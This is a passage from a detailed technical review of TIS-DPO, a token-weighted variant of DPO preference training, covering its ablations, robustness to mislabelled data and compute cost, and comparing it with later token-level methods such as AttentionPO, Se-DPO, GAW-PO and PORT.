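But the TIS-DPO curves show weighted rewards, while the DPO curves show unweighted ones. Suppose a winning response has two tokens, one with weight 4.48 and a log-ratio of 1, the other with weight 0.61 and a log-ratio of −3. The weighted sum is about 2.65, but the unweighted sum is −2, so the response has become less likely. The plot therefore can't show whether TIS-DPO stops winning responses from becoming less likely. Plotting the unweighted sum for both methods would show whether it does.

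On UltraFeedback the gains were smaller but still clear. Llama3-8B averaged 6.6 on MT-bench after DPO, 6.7 after TDPO, 6.9 after TIS-DPO(S) and 7.3 after TIS-DPO(D). The last three had win rates against DPO of 51.8%, 62.5% and 69.2%. These results are the best evidence that the method helps with more than safety. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues also present them as showing that TIS-DPO works for reasoning and maths. MT-bench includes such questions, but the paper reports only per-turn scores and an overall average, so the gain could have come from other kinds of question.

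### Which part of the method matters

To find out what the weights contribute, Liu and colleagues changed one part of TIS-DPO(D) at a time, using LLaMA2-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Version | Safe rate | Harm score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7% | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| Without $\eta$ | 95.3% | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| All weights equal to 1 | 74.9% | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Random weights | 21% | 9.2 | 6.5 |

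With equal weights, the method does no better than DPO, so nearly all of the gain depends on the weights. Random weights do even worse, but they are a poor control. Liu and colleagues describe them as random numbers between $L$ and $U$, which are −0.5 and 1.5. If this description is literal and every value in that range is equally likely, a quarter of the weights are negative. A negative weight reverses the effect of training on a token, making some winning tokens less likely and some losing tokens more likely. These reversals may have caused the drop to 21%, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well the method estimates its weights.

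Perhaps they meant that they chose the log-ratios at random and then exponentiated them as usual. All the weights would then be positive, and one would expect a result closer to equal weighting, because random differences between tokens should largely average out over many pairs.

Liu and colleagues also varied the factor $k$, which multiplies every weight. The weights enter the loss only through their product with $\beta$, so changing $k$ has exactly the same effect as changing $\beta$. The safe rate was 95.8% with $k = 0.5$ and 95.2% with $k = 2$, so the gain doesn't come from the weights simply being larger overall.

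The number $\mu$ controls how much the weights differ. When it is zero, every weight equals $k$, so the run with equal weights provides the result for zero, which their test of $\mu$ left out. As the magnitude of $\mu$ rises from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 2, the safe rate goes from 74.9% to 96.1%, 96.7% and 95.9%. Almost all of the gain appears by 0.5, where weights in winning responses lie between 0.78 and 2.12. The safe rate is nearly the same at 2, where those weights lie between 0.37 and 20. This makes the method easy to tune, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weights correct the data by a precise amount.

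Widening the clamp's limits from −1 and 2 to −2 and 4 also made little difference, with the safe rate falling from 96.2% to 95.8%. With limits of −4 and 8, where a single winning token can have a weight of almost 3,000, the safe rate fell to 91.8% and the win rate dropped from 79.3% to 69.4%.

All four ranges extend further above zero than below it, so the imbalance between winning and losing responses remains in every test and could account for part of the gain. The paper lacks a simple control, which would be to shuffle the estimated weights among the tokens of each response. Shuffling would keep each response's total weight the same and remove only the information about individual tokens. If the safe rate stayed near 97%, the token-level explanation would be wrong.

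### Why prompts work poorly on existing data

The prompted variant, TIS-DPO(P), did about as well as DPO on the human-labelled datasets. With Mistral-7B it did slightly worse, at 80.1% against DPO's 81.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 61.8% against 63.3% on Anthropic-HH. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the text in the datasets and the text the model itself would write.

They tested this with new training data. For each question, LLaMA2-7B wrote the winning response under the harmless prompt and the losing response under the harmful one. TIS-DPO(P) then reached a safe rate of 68.3%, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 57.8% for RLCD, an earlier method that trains a reward model on data of this kind and then uses PPO. TIS-DPO(P) also scored higher than DPO on helpfulness, 7.9 to 7.3.

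There is a mathematical reason to expect this. When $\pi^+$ generates the winning response, the expected log-ratio at each position is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi^-)$, which is never negative. When $\pi^-$ generates the losing response, it is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^- \,\|\, \pi^+)$, which is never positive. So on average, the estimated rewards correctly identify the better response. This isn't guaranteed for text from another source, because the two prompts may change the probability of its words in ways unrelated to safety.

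The experiment supports the explanation, but the prompted variant is still not a good substitute for the others. Its safe rate on the model-written data was 68.3%, lower than the 75.9% the paper lists for it on human-labelled data, while TIS-DPO(D) reached 81.3% on the model-written data. Liu and colleagues call the remaining gap between the two variants slight, but it is 13 points, down from about 21 on the human-labelled data.

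### Do the weights pick out the right words?

No dataset records how much each token matters, so Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the words that contribute most to a response's harmlessness. They ranked the response's tokens by estimated weight and calculated the average percentile of the words GPT-4 listed. If the weights were unrelated to GPT-4's choices, this average would be around 50. It was 88.3 for TIS-DPO(D), 77.8 for TIS-DPO(S) and 69.1 for TIS-DPO(P). The three variants' safe rates followed the same order.

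This is decent evidence that the weights carry information about safety. The standard of comparison is rough, though, because the example answer in the prompt for GPT-4 includes "use" and "any" as well as "unethical". The question was also only about harmlessness, so the test can't show whether the weights identify the important words in a summary or a solution to a maths problem.

Liu and colleagues also found that the average weight rises with a token's position in long responses, both winning and losing. They suspect that the DPO-trained contrastive models give stronger signals once they have more context. But the plotted values can't be the weights from the formula, because the axis for winning responses ends at 0.30 and the formula can't give a winning token less than 0.61. The plot probably shows the log-ratios before the exponential. If so, the real weights in losing responses fall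 with position, because $\mu$ is negative for those responses.

As a remedy, they multiplied the weight of the token at position $N$ by $0.995^{N-1}$. The safe rate rose from 96.7% to 97.9%, and the win rate from 79.3% to 79.9%. Improvements this small could be due to chance. The remedy is also much stronger than the problem: it divides the weight of a token at position 500 by about 12, whereas the whole axis for winning responses covers a range of 0.4, or a factor of 1.5 after the exponential. The decay mostly concentrates training on the start of each response. That may itself help with harmful requests, since the first few words often determine whether the model refuses.

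### Wrong labels

If an annotator labels the wrong response as the winner, DPO pushes every token in the pair the wrong way. This should harm TIS-DPO less, because contrastive models trained on mostly correct labels tend to give low rewards, and therefore low weights, to the bad tokens in a mislabelled winner. Liu and colleagues tested this by swapping the winning and losing responses in 20% of the training pairs.

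| Method | Safe rate, original labels | Safe rate, 20% swapped | Change in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 65.2% | 25.6% to 34.8% |
| TIS-DPO(S) | 89.6% | 84.7% | 10.4% to 15.3% |
| TIS-DPO(D) | 96.7% | 93.2% | 3.3% to 6.8% |

Both variants of TIS-DPO remained well ahead of DPO and lost fewer percentage points. In relative terms the order is reversed, since unsafe answers roughly doubled for TIS-DPO(D) but increased by about a third for DPO. A developer with noisy data would still get a much safer model from TIS-DPO(D) than from DPO, but the claim that the method is less sensitive to noise depends on whether one measures the damage in percentage points or in relative terms. The paper also doesn't specify whether the contrastive models learned from the swapped labels or the original ones. If they learned from the original ones, the weights would contain correct information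 that a developer with noisy data wouldn't have.

### The extra computing cost

Because TIS-DPO(D) needs three rounds of preference training, Liu and colleagues also ran DPO for three epochs to make the comparison fairer. DPO's safe rate rose from 74.4% to 79.8%, and its harm score fell from 5.6 to 4.6. The longer training closed about a quarter of the gap in safe rate between DPO and TIS-DPO(D). The win rates in this comparison are the same as in the main table, so they seem to be against DPO after one epoch. The paper gives no win rates against the longer run.

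The match in compute assumes one epoch of training for each contrastive model. That is correct for (D), but according to the appendix, each of the two models in (S) had three epochs of supervised fine-tuning, which makes seven epochs with the main run. The extra compute is smaller than this suggests, because an epoch of fine-tuning covers only one response from each pair and needs no reference model. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, (S) takes about as much as 3.75 epochs of DPO. By the same count, (D) takes about 3.5, because both contrastive models must also process every response once to produce the weights. DPO therefore used somewhat less compute than either variant, but it improved so slowly over three epochs that another half or three-quarters of an epoch probably would not have closed the gap.

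## How does TIS-DPO compare with other token-level methods, and has later work confirmed it?

By late 2026, researchers had published at least ten other token-level versions of DPO. They differ mainly in where the information about individual tokens comes from:

- TDPO (2024) gives every token the same weight but adds a KL term at each position.
- SePO and cDPO compare two models, as TIS-DPO does. SePO trains one model with DPO on part of the data, compares its token probabilities with the reference model's, and selects tokens accordingly. cDPO, from *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024), compares a positive and a negative model. An unrelated label-smoothing method has the same abbreviation.
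- D²PO (2025) uses position alone and gives earlier tokens more weight.
- OTPO (2025), the optimal-transport method, uses distances between hidden states, the model's internal representations of tokens.
- TI-DPO (2026) combines a bell-shaped curve over positions with a gradient that measures how strongly each token affects the model's output.
- AttentionPO (May 2026) has the model judge which response is better. The weights come from attention, the numbers that control how much each response token influences the one-token verdict.
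- Se-DPO (August 2026) updates the weights during training, using the size of the policy's implicit token rewards and the reference model's uncertainty.
- GAW-PO (October 2026) changes only the weights of losing tokens. A token gets less weight if making it less likely would also undo what the model learns from winning responses.
- PORT (November 2026) ranks token probabilities within a training batch. It lowers the weight at positions where the losing token ranks far above the winning one.

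### The losses side by side

Several of these methods use a loss of the same form as DPO's, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(M(y_w) - M(y_l))]$, and differ only in how they define the score $M(y)$ of a response.

| Method | $M(y)$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta \sum_t h_t$ | all equal to 1 |
| TDPO | $\beta \sum_t (h_t + \bar{K}_t)$ | all equal to 1 |
| TIS-DPO | $\beta \sum_t w_t\,(h_t - K_t)$ | no fixed average |
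| AttentionPO | $\beta\, n \sum_t a_t\, h_t$ | $a_t$ add up to 1 |
| Se-DPO | $\beta \sum_t c_t\, h_t$ | $c_t$ average 1 |

Here $h_t$ and $K_t$ are the token log-ratio and KL divergence from the TIS-DPO loss, $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\bar{K}_t$ is the same divergence with the two models swapped. In the main text of Liu and colleagues' paper, the KL term has the opposite sign and direction to TDPO's, so adding token weights to TDPO does not produce TIS-DPO.

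In AttentionPO and Se-DPO, the total weight of a response always equals its length, as in DPO. These methods therefore avoid TIS-DPO's imbalance between winning and losing responses.

PORT instead gives each position one weight, which the winning and losing tokens there share even if the two are unrelated. With the settings that *PORT* reports, the weight is $1.5\,e^{-0.3\,(F_l - F_w)}$, where $F_l$ and $F_w$ are the ranks of the losing and winning tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. All weights therefore lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so the largest is less than twice the smallest. Because they all exceed 1, PORT also trains with a higher effective $\beta$ than the DPO runs it is compared with, which could explain part of its advantage.

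### Does a larger weight tighten or loosen the KL constraint?

TIS-DPO's derivation implies that a larger weight on a token keeps the policy closer to the reference model at that token. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* derives the same effect and defends it by arguing that the most important tokens dominate the reward, so a model is most likely to exploit the reward's errors there.

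Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, claim the opposite: a larger weight, which they call credit, lets the policy move further. They give each position its own coefficient $\beta_t$ and define credit as $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, so that more credit means a smaller penalty. Their equation for the reward is

$$r_t = \beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c)} + \beta_t \log Z_t$$

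where $c$ without a subscript is the preceding text. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta_t = 0.05$, which gives a credit of 2. The equation multiplies the log-ratio by 0.05, but the Se-DPO loss multiplies it by $c_t\beta = 0.2$. To follow from the equation, the loss would have to divide by the credit. By the same equation, a multiplier of 0.2 belongs to a token with a tighter constraint than the standard 0.1, so Se-DPO's loss does the reverse of what its derivation promises.

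Zhao and colleagues are probably closer to the truth about what happens in training, because a larger weight produces a larger gradient. They report that high-credit tokens account for a larger share of the implicit reward, but this is weak evidence because the credit itself depends on the size of that reward. A better test would give the same tokens different weights in separate runs and measure how far the policy moved at each token.

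*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful interpretation. They accept $\beta w_t$ as a rough description of a token's penalty but not as an exact derivation because, as in TIS-DPO, the same context can have different coefficients in the winning and losing responses. They call their own weighted loss a "contrastive surrogate", a useful substitute for the original objective that isn't mathematically equivalent to it.

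### The cost of extra models

The most common objection to TIS-DPO is that it needs extra models to estimate the weights. Here is the approximate total cost of several methods, including the main training run:

| Method | Extra work | Cost relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO(D) | two more DPO runs, then scoring every response | 3.5 |
| GAW-PO | comparing gradients for every pair | 2.6 |
| TIS-DPO(P) | two forward passes per pair | 1.5 |
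| AttentionPO | two forward passes per pair | 1.5 |
| Se-DPO | a small network and an uncertainty calculation | 1.07 |
| PORT | ranking probabilities already computed | about 1 |

The figures for GAW-PO and Se-DPO come from measured GPU-hours and training time. The others are estimates that count a backward pass as two forward passes.

The prompted variant takes only about as much computation as AttentionPO, but a comparison table in *Se-DPO* lists TIS-DPO in general as requiring "2 extra LLMs". Dutulescu and colleagues also point out that weights computed before training can be reused across many runs. This applies to TIS-DPO too, so a developer who trains 20 versions of a model on the same data needs the contrastive models only once.

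PORT mistakenly refers to an external reward model, but the risk it raises of wrong generalisation is reasonable, because contrastive models trained on bad labels can learn the wrong patterns. PORT has a similar weakness, however. When the model assigns a much higher probability to the losing token than to the winning one, PORT treats this as a sign that the label is wrong. But if a model habitually flatters users and annotators reject the flattery, the flattering tokens will be probable and the labels will be right. PORT would then reduce the weight where the model needs correcting, although its narrow range of weights limits the damage.

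### Do fixed weights go stale?

Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed weights like those of TIS-DPO become outdated, because the tokens that matter most change as the model learns. In a Se-DPO run, only 33.6% of the tokens that ranked in the top fifth by credit early in training were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

However, Se-DPO's credit comes from a small neural network that is also learning during the run, so some of the change may come from the network. The overlap in the size of the implicit rewards during ordinary DPO is more relevant to TIS-DPO. Zhao and colleagues measured it at 56% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 examples. That is still considerable change, but much less than the headline figure.

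Se-DPO also outperformed a fixed version called Static-Credit on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preference labels from PairRM, an automatic annotator, DPO won 41.7% of comparisons, Static-Credit 42.3% and Se-DPO 47.2%. With labels from another annotator, ArmoRM, the figures were 40.8%, 41.2% and 50.6%.

These results are weak evidence about TIS-DPO, because Static-Credit uses Se-DPO's own credit, frozen when the warm-up phase ends. That is about 4% of the way through training, when the implicit rewards are small and noisy. The network that calculates credit doesn't start learning until after the warm-up, so if Static-Credit used it without separate training, the frozen values came from an untrained network. TIS-DPO(D) takes its weights from contrastive models that have finished training. Zhao and colleagues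 found that the ranking of tokens gradually settles, which is a reason to expect weights from the end of a run to be better than weights from the start. They could test this by freezing the credit from the end of a run and using it to train a new model.

Se-DPO's gains also came with lower scores on MT-bench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 7.9 before any preference training, but 7.4 after Se-DPO with PairRM labels and 6.9 with ArmoRM labels. With DPO, it scored 8.0 and 8.2. In the PairRM run, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for maths. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low average to these last three categories, but they give no category scores for DPO, so it isn't clear how much Se-DPO lowered the scores in those categories.

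### Do the weights favour punctuation?

Another objection is that DPO's implicit reward can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this finding to *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Hongzhan Chen and colleagues, 2025). The problem matters for TIS-DPO(D), which compares the implicit rewards of two models.

Taking the difference should remove some of the problem. If both contrastive models make line breaks more likely by the same factor, the change cancels. But if winning responses contain more bulleted lists than losing ones, the two models will probably assign different probabilities to line breaks, and the formatting will affect the weights. The clamp can't prevent this, because it treats line breaks and words the same way.

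Liu and colleagues' check against GPT-4 doesn't resolve this because they didn't report how punctuation ranked. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problem occurs early in training and fades as the rewards stabilize, but they don't show this by tracking the weight of punctuation over time.

Some punctuation does deserve a high weight. Dutulescu and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for a JSON array (a list in a standard data format) and no other text. The losing response breaks this instruction by starting with the three backticks that open a code block, and GAW-PO gives those backticks a high weight. In another example, the prompt has no such rule and the same backticks get a low weight. A useful test would therefore have to check whether the weight fits the context, not just count how often punctuation gets a high weight.

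### Comparisons by other teams

The AttentionPO paper compares several token-level methods on AlpacaEval, using a win rate that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The two starting models are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.6% | 9.2% |
| TI-DPO | 35.4% | 9.9% |
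| TDPO | 37.7% | 12.0% |
| DPO | 49.0% | 22.9% |
| OTPO | 51.3% | 24.2% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 21.6% |

AttentionPO leads by a wide margin on the first model but scores slightly below DPO on the second. SimPO, a variant of DPO without token weights, scored 56.8% and 32.3%, so token weights are not the only way to improve on DPO.

The very low scores for TDPO and TI-DPO should be treated with caution. The AttentionPO team retrained both methods and couldn't explain why they did so badly. The team tried only two $\beta$ values for them, 0.01 and 0.1, and chose the lower. For AttentionPO, it searched down to 0.001 and chose 0.005, so TDPO and TI-DPO might also have improved with a lower $\beta$. In Dutulescu and colleagues' experiments, TI-DPO performed almost as well as DPO.

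A further AttentionPO experiment gives better evidence that the choice of weights matters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 48.5% instead of 60.8% when trained with weights from the weaker SFT model. The SFT model reached 27.0% instead of 21.6% when trained with weights from the Instruct model. The loss and the total weight of each response stayed the same, so the differences must come from how the weights were spread over the tokens. This supports the general idea behind TIS-DPO, but not its particular way of estimating weights.

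TIS-DPO is missing from the AttentionPO comparison and from the results tables in *Se-DPO* and *PORT*. Its omission from *PORT* is especially unfortunate because that paper calls TIS-DPO the most closely related work and tests training on wrong labels, where Liu and colleagues also report an advantage for TIS-DPO. With 30% of the labels in Anthropic-HH flipped, PORT produced safe answers to 55% of test prompts, compared with 42% for DPO. The test had only 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

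### A rerun of TIS-DPO

Dutulescu and colleagues did rerun TIS-DPO. They used the (D) variant to train Olmo-3-7B, an open model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, on about 209,000 preference pairs. They then tested it on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning, coding and question answering, with three runs per method. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | DPO | TIS-DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
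| MATH (competition maths) | 68.7 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.4 | 21.9 | 24.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 45.5 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.9 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 34.1 | 29.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 42.0 |

TIS-DPO had the second-best average of the eight methods and beat DPO on nine of the 11 benchmarks, but its average lead over DPO was only 0.32 points. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.22 points for that lead, if errors on the benchmarks are independent. The result is encouraging but could be due to chance, and a developer would have to decide whether such a small gain justifies three and a half times the compute.

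GAW-PO's lead over TIS-DPO in the main table is also uncertain, because much of it may come from the learning rate. GAW-PO's rate was five times as high as the one used for DPO and TIS-DPO. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained DPO and GAW-PO at the same high rate, the two performed similarly at $\beta$ values around the standard 0.1.

The rerun doesn't test the large safety gains that Liu and colleagues reported, because none of the 11 benchmarks measures safety. It also changed the method in two ways. First, it used a half-strength version of TDPO's KL term, which probably made little difference, since removing the term barely affected the original results. Second, it normalised the weights within each response. If this set their average to one, as in the team's TI-DPO runs, it removed the imbalance in total weight between winning and losing responses.

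That second change could matter a great deal, judging by another of Dutulescu and colleagues' experiments. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.8. Giving every losing token a weight of 0.489, with winning tokens still at 1, averaged 45.7, and giving losing tokens random weights between 0 and 1 averaged 44.5. So most of the recovery came from reducing the total weight of losing responses. Choosing the right tokens added about two points, more than half of which came from a single coding benchmark, HumanEval+.

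The same effect could explain some of the gain that Liu and colleagues reported. The small lead in the rerun fits this explanation, but the model, data and benchmarks also differed. To separate the causes, someone would have to repeat the original safety experiments with and without normalised weights.
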